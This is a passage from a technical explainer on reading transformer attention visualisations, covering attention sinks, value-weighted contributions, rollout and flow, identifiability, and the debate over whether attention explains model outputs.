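The last two rows are the best evidence that the sum-to-1 rule matters, because they differ only in that rule. To compare them, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their total when counting sinks, but not when running the model. The result also held in a model with 1 billion parameters, where undivided sigmoid attention cut the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2% but slightly raised the loss. In the second row, the extra key became the sink in 73% of heads. Because its value was fixed at zero, these heads could put their weight on it without adding any content.

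### Sinks as a brake on mixing

This explains why an idle head would need a sink, but not why so many heads are idle. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that idle heads keep the model from mixing its tokens too much. Every head that spreads its attention makes the vectors at different positions a little more alike. Over dozens of layers, this could blur the differences the model needs.

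Barbero and colleagues base their argument on how a change in one token spreads to another. The change can travel along many routes through the layers. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it, and the total effect is at most a constant times the sum of these contributions. A route of three steps with weights of 0.5 contributes 0.125. If a sink takes most of the attention and leaves weights of 0.05, the same route contributes 0.000125. Longer texts and deeper models offer more routes, so they predict stronger sinks in both.

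Fairly direct evidence links sinks to the length of the training texts. In models of about 120 million parameters, trained on the same number of tokens but with different maximum text lengths, sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, although the models reached similar losses.

To test the effect of model size, they compared the share of heads in three versions of Llama 3.1 that gave the first token more than 0.8 of the attention. The share was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Gu and colleagues had found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families. They used a lower threshold of 0.3, which may explain part of the difference, since nearly all heads in Llama-3-8B already exceed it.

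Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the change through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text. This is weaker evidence for the theory because a model can break down when it loses a token it has always had, and might then spread changes more widely for other reasons. In one of their own small models, removing such a token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

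One head in Gemma 7B's first layer fits the idea of an idle state well. It attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-text token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a general claim about tasks like this, where a response depends on a trigger.

### Nothing, a constant or information?

The softmax and mixing explanations are compatible. A model with unnormalised sigmoid attention has no sinks, but it can still limit mixing because its heads can give every token a low weight.

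Researchers disagree more about what a head takes from a sink. Clark and colleagues and Barbero and colleagues think it takes close to nothing, while Sun and colleagues think it takes a constant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes another view, that the model stores information in the sink and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026) likewise cites an analysis that finds structured, global information in the sink.

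In GPT-2 and similar models, the attention mask limits this last possibility. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector can't contain information about later words. If it is always the same beginning-of-text token, its key and value in each head are the same for every text, and only the amount of attention it receives can vary. A sink further into the text, such as a period, could store information about the words before it, and [SEP] in BERT could store information about the whole input.

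A fan is also weak evidence of how important its head is. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* points out that a model can depend on its first token even when many of the heads that attend to that token are redundant.

In diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right, the fan may move. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the sink can change position from round to round, and it often falls on mask tokens or white space.

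### Hiding the special tokens

exBERT has a switch that hides special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP] and rescales the other weights so that each row sums to 1 again. The model doesn't run again. If S is the set of hidden tokens, the new weight from token i to token j is

A'_ij = A_ij / (1 − Σ_{s∈S} A_is)

The sum in the brackets is the share of token i's attention that went to the hidden tokens. The larger this share, the more the remaining weights grow.

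| Row | dogs | chase | cats | [SEP] | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head a, "chase", original | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
| Head a, "chase", rescaled | 0.889 | 0.056 | 0.056 | hidden | 1.11 |
| Head c, "cats", original | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | |
| Head c, "cats", rescaled | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | hidden | 20 |

Head a looks almost the same as before. In head c, "cats" now has a heavy curve to "dogs", which makes a nearly idle head look strongly focused on one word. The weight on "dogs" was already three times the weight on "chase", but the original drawing also showed how little attention the two words received.

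The switch shows which words a head gives the most weight when it attends to words. Rescaling never changes how the words in a row rank by weight. Clark and colleagues' grammar test used only the largest weight in each row, and leaving out [CLS] and [SEP] made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. Judging how strongly two words are connected requires the original weights.

A viewer should therefore show the hidden share of attention beside each attending token. From a label of 95% next to "cats", the reader would know that the curves represent only 5% of its attention. Alternatively, the viewer could hide the special tokens without rescaling, which would keep the curves in head c faint.

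In an aggregated view, the result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after rescaling. In the earlier example, head a attends to "dogs" and the layer's other eleven heads attend almost entirely to [SEP]. Averaging the heads before rescaling gives "dogs" a weight of 0.63. Rescaling each head before averaging gives 0.26, because each of the other eleven heads then counts as much as head a.

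Hiding special tokens doesn't solve the problem when the sink is an ordinary word. If "dogs" is the first token GPT-2 receives in "dogs chase cats", a heavy curve from "chase" to "dogs" could mean either that the head links verbs to their subjects or that "dogs" is the sink. Adding words at the start can help distinguish the two. In "Yesterday the dogs chase cats", the curve from "chase" should still run to "dogs" if the head links verbs to their subjects, but should move to "Yesterday" if "dogs" was only the sink.

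### Models with output gates or a sink term

Newer designs let a head stay quiet without a sink. Qiu and colleagues add an output gate, which multiplies the head's mixture of values by numbers between 0 and 1 before the output projection:

gated output_i = (g_i ⊙ Σ_j A_ij v_j) W_O, with g_i = sigmoid(x_i W_g)

Here x_i is the attending token's vector, W_g is a learned matrix, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If g_i is near zero, the head adds almost nothing at position i, whichever tokens it attends to. Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in language models with 15 billion parameters.

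| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% |
| On the output, separate for each head and each number | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| On the output, one number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The sink hardly shrinks with the last gate, which can't close. This suggests a gate removes the sink because it can silence a head, not simply because it adds another calculation. The low average values also mean that heads in the gated models are still quiet much of the time. The first output gate in the table also improved the model's predictions, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76.

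With a gate, an attention view shows fewer curves fanning to the first token, but idle heads are harder to spot because they no longer point at a sink. Each row of an idle head still sums to 1, so the view may show a heavy curve between two words while the gate reduces the head's output almost to zero. A view of such a model should therefore show the gate values as well. If there is one gate per head, the view could multiply each row by the gate value so that idle rows look faint.

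OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, change the softmax instead. Their model card describes a learned number for each head in the denominator. If s_ij is the scaled score from token i to token j and b_h is the learned number for head h, the weight is

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b_h) + Σ_l exp(s_il))

The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so that share adds nothing to the output. Since exp(b_h) is always above zero, the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. For example, if the exponentials of the scores are 3, 1 and 1 for "dogs", "chase" and "cats", and exp(b_h) is 95, the weights are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and the row sums to 0.05.

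The displayed rows of gpt-oss therefore sum to less than 1 if a viewer draws the weights as the Hugging Face library returns them. The library's standard attention code for gpt-oss adds the sink as an extra column, applies softmax, and removes the column before returning the table. The missing part of each row is the share that went to the sink. Even the first token, which always gives itself a weight of 1 in GPT-2, can give itself much less in gpt-oss. A viewer that rescales these rows to sum to 1 would create the same false impression as exBERT's switch does in head c.

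A sink term doesn't guarantee that the fans disappear. Xiao and colleagues tested a simpler version, proposed by Evan Miller, in which the extra term is always 1, and their small model still relied on its first few tokens. The term in gpt-oss is more flexible because each head learns its own, but within a head it is the same for every query. Measuring the attention that gpt-oss's first token receives would show whether the model still has sinks among its real tokens.

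## Does a thick curve show how much information moved, and from which word?

A thick curve from "cats" to [SEP] shows that a head gave [SEP] a large weight. It doesn't show how much information moved, because the head multiplies the weight by a vector that may be long or short, and the drawing leaves this vector out. It also doesn't show that the information came only from [SEP], because above the first layer the vector also contains information from other tokens.

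### Weight times length

Kobayashi and colleagues measure the contribution of token j to a head's output at token i by the length of the vector that the head adds:

contribution_ij = ‖A_ij v_j W_O‖ = A_ij ‖v_j W_O‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector v_j W_O is token j's value vector after the output projection.

In head c of the running example, "cats" gives [SEP] a weight of 0.95. The lengths in this table are invented.

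| Attended token | Weight from "cats" | Length of v_j W_O | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.03 | 5 | 0.15 |
| chase | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| cats | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| [SEP] | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

"Dogs" contributes more than [SEP], although its curve is about 30 times thinner. All four contributions are small, so this doesn't show that head c's role is to link objects to subjects. With the same vector length and the weight of 0.80 from head a, "dogs" would contribute 4.

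To measure how much the lengths vary, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged 22% of their mean. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

The lengths also vary with the type of token. For [SEP], weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so thicker curves to [SEP] tend to represent shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. As a result, special tokens and punctuation contribute little despite their large weights, which supports the view that a head attending to [SEP] is mostly idle.

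Common words have short vectors too. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and vector length, but only 0.06 between rank and attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore limits the influence of common words mainly through vector length, which ordinary curves don't show.

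### A test on translation

People can mark which source word corresponds to each word of a translation, and these markings give a standard for testing weights and contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English model five times and matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest contribution. The table shows the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement with the human markings.

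| Quantity used for matching | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 68.5 | 29.8 |
| Weight × length | 60.4 | 25.0 |

Two established alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. The contributions are therefore a better guide than the weights, though only modestly better in the best layer.

The choice of which English word to match with each row of attention made a larger difference. When the model has just read "a" and is about to write "student", early layers attend to the German word for "a", while later layers attend to the one for "student". The figures above match each row with the word just read. Matching it with the word about to be written raised the lowest error rate to 47.7 for weights and 41.4 for contributions. In a model that writes from left to right, a curve may therefore relate to the next word rather than the word printed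 beside it.

### Drawing the contributions

Contributions also offer a better way to combine heads. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from all the heads in a layer before measuring the length:

combined contribution_ij = ‖Σ_h A_ij^(h) v_j^(h) W_O^(h)‖

If two heads each attend to "dogs" with a weight of 0.80 but write opposite vectors, their combined contribution is 0, while an aggregated view of the weights would show a sum of 1.60. Contributions from different tokens can also cancel, so even a drawing of each token's combined contribution doesn't show how large the layer's output is.

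Few viewers draw value-weighted attention. Some of the interactive figures by Elhage and colleagues scale each weight by the length of the value vector at the attended token. BertViz and exBERT don't. However, a user could calculate contributions with Kobayashi and colleagues' published code and load them into BertViz's head view in place of the weights.

Contributions can exceed 1, so they need rescaling before they are drawn. Dividing them by the largest contribution in the whole layer keeps an idle head's curves faint. Dividing each row by its own total would give "dogs" a value of 0.46 in head c and make the head look active.

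A contribution that is large within its head may still be small compared with the vector already at that position. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* leaves that vector out of its main analysis. The follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), includes both it and layer normalization, and concludes that attention between tokens affects the vectors less than researchers had assumed. A third paper by the same group, listed in a 2024 talk on Speaker Deck, uses attention maps to analyse the feed-forward networks.

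### Where a head attends and what it writes

The vector's length still doesn't show its content, which depends on W_V and W_O. Elhage and colleagues call this part of a head the OV circuit, and the part that determines where it attends the QK circuit.

One can estimate the OV circuit's effect on the next token by multiplying v_j W_O by the unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into a score for every vocabulary entry. The result approximates how the head would raise or lower each score if its output skipped the later layers and the final normalization.

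An induction head usually raises the score of the token it attends to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe a head that does the opposite. It is layer 10, head 7 of GPT-2 small, counting from 0, and it works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers already favour a word as the next token, and that word occurs earlier in the text.
2. The head's query contains this prediction and matches the key of the earlier occurrence, so the head attends to it.
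3. The head's output lowers the score of that word.

Suppose the text is "The dog barked at the cat, and the", and the earlier layers strongly favour "dog" as the next word. A copy-suppression head would produce a thick curve from the last "the" back to "dog" and make "dog" less likely. A head that made "dog" more likely could produce the same curve. Suppression can improve the model's predictions when earlier layers give a repeated word too high a probability.

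Cody Rushing, a co-author, independently came across copy suppression while studying backup behaviour, in which the rest of a model partly makes up for a component that researchers have removed. A component that suppresses a prediction can contribute to this, because it suppresses less once the source of the prediction is gone.

### Can different weights produce the same output?

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) raise another problem with reading the weights as an explanation of the output. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and prove that the weights are not identifiable for long texts.

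If each value vector in a head holds only one number, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, then the attention weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give the same output. The thickest curve goes to the middle token in the first drawing, and the two thickest go to the outer tokens in the second, but later layers receive the same number from the head in both cases.

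In general, let a be one row of weights and T the matrix whose rows are the vectors v_j W_O. The output for that row is aT. A change ã in the weights leaves the output unchanged if

ãT = 0, with the numbers in ã summing to 0

For a text of n tokens and value vectors of length d_v, this puts at most d_v + 1 independent conditions on the n weights, so at least n − d_v − 1 independent changes remain possible. The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive.

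Each value vector in BERT-base has 64 numbers. With 128 tokens, each row of attention weights can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output. A 20-token sentence normally has no such directions, so this objection doesn't apply to the short examples people usually load into a viewer.

Brunner and colleagues isolate the part of a row that affects the output, which they call effective attention, by subtracting the row's projection onto the directions that T maps to zero. On Wikipedia passages, effective attention and ordinary weights were identical below 64 tokens and became less similar as the texts grew longer. The peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared from effective attention, which agrees with the small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

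Effective attention isn't simply a more accurate set of weights, though. In the three-token example, its values are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. The third token has the largest value, although the model gave it a weight of only 0.2 and the second token 0.6. The method finds the numbers with the smallest sum of squares that produce the same output. These numbers need not sum to 1, and some can be negative.

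Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the earlier proof considers only how the head mixes values. An alternative matrix of attention weights matters only if queries and keys could have produced it. Because each key has d_k numbers, the matrix of scores before softmax can have at most d_k independent rows, which rules out some alternatives. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof suggested, but still not always unique.

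They also suggest shortening the keys or making the value vectors as long as the token embeddings. In tests on ten text-classification datasets, greater identifiability didn't reduce performance.

A viewer reads the attention weights directly from the model, so they are not in doubt. But in a long text, the visible pattern may not matter, because a different pattern might have given the later layers the same vector.

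### How much of a word remains at its position?

From the second layer on, the vector at the end of a curve is a mixture of several tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens in length.

They calculated how sensitive the vector at each position is to a small change in each input token. The contribution of input token i to the vector e_j at position j is

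c_ij = ‖∂e_j / ∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j / ∂x_k‖

The contributions to one vector sum to 1, so if the vector depended only on the token printed at its position, that token's contribution would be 1.

| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Share of positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the last layer, a position's own token typically accounts for only about a tenth of the total, though this is still roughly six times its share under an even split over 58 tokens. Most of the rest comes from nearby words, but distant words contribute more in the later layers.

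These percentages measure sensitivity, which isn't quite the same as the amount of information. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that gradients ignore the size of the value being multiplied. If b = ka, the gradient of b with respect to a is k whether a is tiny or enormous.

A second experiment by Brunner and colleagues gives more support for trusting the token labels. They trained a linear map to recover the input vectors from a layer's vectors, then matched each result to the nearest input token in the same text. This identified the right token at 93% of positions in the last layer. Without the trained map, the vectors stayed close to their own inputs up to layer 4 and then moved away from them.

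Position could explain part of this success, because BERT's input vectors encode each token's place in the text as well as the token itself. Brunner and colleagues argue against this, citing evidence that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3.

The results of the two experiments are compatible, because a vector can retain enough of the original word to identify it among a few dozen candidates even when most of the vector's sensitivity is to other words. A curve to "dogs" in layer 10 therefore usually ends at a vector that could be used to recover "dogs", but the head may be using other information in that vector, such as the fact that "dogs" is the subject of "chase".

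### Attention rollout

One way to deal with mixing is to trace the weights back to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduces attention rollout, which treats each weight as the proportion of a vector that comes from one position in the layer below, and multiplies these proportions along every route to the input.

The derivation starts from a simplified layer. Let X_l contain the vectors at all positions before layer l, and W_l the layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads. If we ignore the value and output matrices, normalization and the feedforward network, the layer adds the attention mixture to the existing vectors:

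X_(l+1) = X_l + W_l X_l = (W_l + I) X_l

The identity matrix I has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. It stands for the residual connection, which carries each vector forward at its own position. Each row of W_l sums to 1, and so does each row of I, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the sum to make every row total 1 again:

A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

For a model with L layers, the rollout is the product of these matrices:

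R = A_L × A_(L−1) × ... × A_1

The entry R_ij estimates input token j's share of the final vector at position i. Matrix multiplication multiplies the weights along each route from token j to position i, then adds up the products for all the routes.

Suppose a model has two layers and reads "dogs chase cats". In layer 1, "chase" gives all its attention to "dogs". In layer 2, "cats" gives all its attention to "chase". Every other token attends only to itself. The rows that matter are:

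| Row | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "chase", with residual | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "cats", with residual | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, "cats", with residual | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rollout over both layers, "cats" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row combines half of what "cats" had after layer 1 with half of what "chase" had. A quarter of "cats" therefore comes from "dogs", although neither layer has a curve between the two words. A head view of layer 2 would show only the curve from "cats" to "chase".

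### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, an algorithm finds the largest amount the pipes could carry between that token and a later position. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so a route with two weights of 0.5 counts as 0.5 rather than 0.25.

In the example, the flow between the final "cats" and each of the three input words is 0.5. The three values total 1.5 because the algorithm calculates each one separately, even though "dogs" and "chase" share a pipe in layer 2. Attention flow is therefore better at showing which tokens could matter than at dividing the total among them.

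Attention flow also takes much longer to compute than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computing time grows with the square of the text length for rollout and with the fourth power for attention flow, so doubling the length makes attention flow take 16 times as long.

### How well do these estimates match the model's behaviour?

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where the important word is known. Given a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets", a model has to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. They trained a small transformer with six layers and eight heads, which was right 96% of the time.

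They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" symbol and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the tokens' ranking by importance with their ranking by attention from [CLS]. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 examples.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
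| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods match the measured importance far better than the weights do. But the weights in the first layer, where each position still holds only its own token, match it almost as well as either method does at its best. For this task, a user could have learned nearly as much from an ordinary view of the first layer.

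The advantage almost vanished with a different model and task. On 100 examples from a version of BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the three methods had average correlations of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 in the last layer. This test compared the methods with gradients rather than with replaced words. Individual correlations varied by about 0.2 around these averages, so the ranking of the methods means little.

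Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how BERT fills in a pronoun. For "The author talked to Sara about [MASK] book", both rollout and flow pointed to the person who matched the pronoun BERT preferred. For "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", only flow did. Two examples are too few to establish which method is more reliable.

### Objections to rollout

Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption. If attention supplied only 10% of each vector in the "dogs chase cats" example, the share of "dogs" in "cats" would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it treats an attention sink as a major source even when the sink adds almost nothing. Averaging the heads makes this worse, because idle heads count as much as active ones.

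In GPT-2 and similar models, the attention mask also distorts rollout. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the second always divides its attention evenly between both. With the residual connection, the second token keeps 0.75 of itself in each layer and takes 0.25 from the first. After 12 layers, only 0.75^12, or about 0.03, of the second token remains. Rollout therefore attributes 97% of its final vector to the first token, although no layer favours that token. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge the bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

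*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises how Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods. They took importance scores from the same models the methods were meant to explain, rather than from an independent benchmark, and compared the methods only with raw attention. The paper making this criticism did not test attention flow, because it was too slow.

Its own method combines the attention matrices with gradients and relevance scores for a chosen class, and removes negative contributions. It can therefore produce different pictures for "positive review" and "negative review". Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it produces the same picture for every class.

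### Interfaces that follow attention across layers

DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, built an interface around the same problem. Despite its name, it doesn't use the maximum-flow calculation. It is designed for BERT models that classify texts from the final vector at [CLS], and it works backwards from there:

1. It starts with [CLS] in the last layer and finds every token that receives more than a chosen weight from [CLS] in at least one head.
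2. It repeats the search from each of those tokens in the layer below.
3. It continues until it reaches the first layer.

The result is a graph drawn as rings, with [CLS] in the centre and earlier layers further out. Small marks beside each token show which of the 12 heads are involved. If the user selects two tokens in different layers, the interface highlights all routes between them. It can also overlay two models, with turquoise for the original BERT, purple for a version trained further on one task, and orange for what they share.

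In one example, the task is to decide whether "Hepburn's family will receive the proceeds" implies that the proceeds go to Hepburn's family. The user selects "go" near the centre and "receive" further out. In the fine-tuned model, the highlighted routes cross from one sentence to the other and pass through "family" and "hepburn". In examples of sentence pairs that weren't paraphrases, a fine-tuned model attended to the phrases that made them different.

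The graph is easier to read than a rollout matrix because it hides weak links, but it doesn't show what proportion gets through each route. A route counts if every link is above the threshold, however little gets through. For example, three links of 0.3 multiply to only 0.027. The graph also has no separate link for the residual connection, so it can miss information that stays at its position.

DeRose and colleagues argue that their paraphrase examples show tokens keeping their identity in deep layers. The argument is partly circular, because the interface labels each position with its input word regardless of what the vector contains.

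The study collected comments from three language researchers and seven people recruited online. The online participants all thought the further-trained model attended more to relevant details, but some found parts of the interface hard to use. One researcher also found the central drawing complex. The study didn't test whether users could predict what the models would do.

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, replace rollout's equal split with a measurement. If δ is the vector that attention adds at a position and x is the vector already there, attention gets the share

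attention share = ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖x‖)

The program draws the shares as bands of varying width that run from the output back through the attention layers, the feedforward networks and the residual stream. It also labels each point with the vocabulary entries closest to its vector, which gives the reader some idea of what the vector contains at that depth.

Within attention, however, InTraVisTo divides the band among the attended tokens by their average weight over the heads, so an attention sink with a short value vector can still receive a wide band. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, would correct this.

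Brunello and colleagues used the program to study an error by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Asked to reverse 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. The correct 8 appeared in the output of a feedforward network around layer 29 but never reached the final prediction. When they inserted the vector for 8 into the model, it wrote 432348313, with the 8 in the right place but an extra digit at the end. The labels had located a relevant point, though the intervention also disturbed later steps.

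### Which features make a head attend?

Rollout and similar methods start from the attention weights, so they can't show why a head attended to a token. The neuron view splits each attention score into 64 products, but the individual numbers in a query often have no clear meaning. The score is easier to interpret when it is split by feature. Features are directions in the residual stream that represent something recognisable, such as "plural noun".

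Suppose the vector at the attending position is a sum of features f_a, and the vector at the attended position a sum of features g_b. If we leave out bias terms and treat normalization as fixed, the score divides into one term for each pair:

q_i · k_j = Σ_a Σ_b (f_a W_Q) · (g_b W_K)

In head a, the score of "chase" for "dogs" was 22.18 before we divided it by 8. The score might break down as follows, using invented features.

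| Feature at "chase" | Feature at "dogs" | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Plural noun | 15.00 |
| Verb | Start of sentence | 4.00 |
| Present tense | Plural noun | 3.00 |
| Present tense | Start of sentence | 0.18 |
| Total | | 22.18 |

The curve would then depend mostly on the match between a verb's query and a noun's key, and only slightly on word order. A pair of features affects the weights only if it scores higher for some tokens in the row than for others, so a feature shared by every attended token has no effect.

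Researchers at Anthropic developed this approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They obtain the features by training a separate network to express the model's vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. These sums only approximate the vectors, so part of each score remains unexplained.

Anthropic's researchers also study behaviour spread over several heads, which they call attention superposition. Three heads might each give "dogs" a weight of 0.25 and write the same feature, so that together they have about as much effect as one similar head with a weight of 0.75. A head view would show three thin curves, which a reader could easily overlook. exBERT's pair 5-[6,9], which seemed to find direct objects although neither head did so alone, may be an example.

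A single head can also take part in several behaviours. For example, the line-break head in Claude 3.5 Haiku also connects the parts of split words. Its curves look alike in both cases, but the pairs of features that produce them may differ.

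## Does an attention view explain the model's output?

Two published examples with GPT-2 suggest opposite answers. In the first, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* gives GPT-2 small the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She". The model continues with a line of speech that fits the nurse. When the last word is "He" instead, the continuation is "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which fits the doctor. In one head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". The curves and the text follow the same stereotype, which suggests that one may explain the other.

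In the second example, Hoover and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "doctor" in exBERT's sentence about the man who visited the nurse. GPT-2 switched from "her" (90%) to "him" (68%), but the attention patterns in the last three layers looked essentially the same.

The two prompts in the first example differ only in the pronoun, so the pronoun must cause the change in attention. But "doctor" is also the subject of the first sentence and "nurse" its object. Swapping the two nouns would show whether the head responds to the occupations or to their grammatical roles. It would not show whether the continuation depends on this head. The paper is suitably careful in calling the head a source of potential bias.

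The value vectors help explain the second example. If "told" gives the occupation word a weight of 0.30 in both sentences, the head adds 0.30 times the value vector of "nurse" in one and 0.30 times that of "doctor" in the other. Its output therefore differs even though the curves are identical. Hoover and colleagues also compared the patterns only by eye and in three layers, so they may have missed smaller differences or differences in earlier layers.

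### Can different weights give the same prediction?

Researchers distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. A faithful explanation reflects how the model actually produced its output. The curve from "She" to "nurse" is plausible. The dispute that began in 2019 is about whether attention is also faithful.

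Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. The network produces a vector h_t for each word, and a single attention layer then gives each word a weight α_t. For a task with two possible answers, the prediction is

prediction = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

where θ is a learned vector and σ turns the result into a probability.

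If the weights explain the prediction, they should at least agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights' ranking of words with the rankings from two such measures, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and the leave-one-out score measures how much the prediction changes when they delete the word. The table gives average τ values, with a range where the two answer classes differ.

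| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simple encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simple encoder in the last column processes each word separately, and its attention weights agree with the gradients much better. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM weakens the agreement because it mixes information from different words before the attention layer weighs them. Each weight then applies to a mixture of words, although a heat map shows it over a single word.

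Kendall's τ has a weakness here, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, because a long text contains many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also affect the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and in most tasks those two agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with the BiLSTM's attention.

In their second experiment, they changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The prediction often hardly moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights whose difference from the originals was close to the maximum possible.

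In one negative film review, the original attention weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was". The model predicted 0.01 in both cases, where 0 is negative. If the BiLSTM has already spread the negative tone of "waste" across the vectors of all the words, almost any mixture of them will be negative.

The diabetes records were an exception. When the model detected the disease, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record identify diabetes almost by themselves.

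### Removing the words with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which original words those vectors represent. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers. Some models had one attention layer over words, and others had a second layer over sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer.

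Serrano and Smith set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final classification step. exBERT's switch for special tokens rescales the weights in the same way, but changes only the drawing.

Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random item. But in one family of models, neither removal changed the model's decision in about 84% to 90% of cases. This is partly because inputs can be redundant. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

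They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should achieve this with few removals. Ranking by attention beat a random order, but ranking by gradient often did better. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the simple encoder.

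Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient often worked slightly better than using the gradient alone. Hao and colleagues' attribution scores for transformers combine weights and gradients in a similar way.

### The reply: an explanation or the only one?

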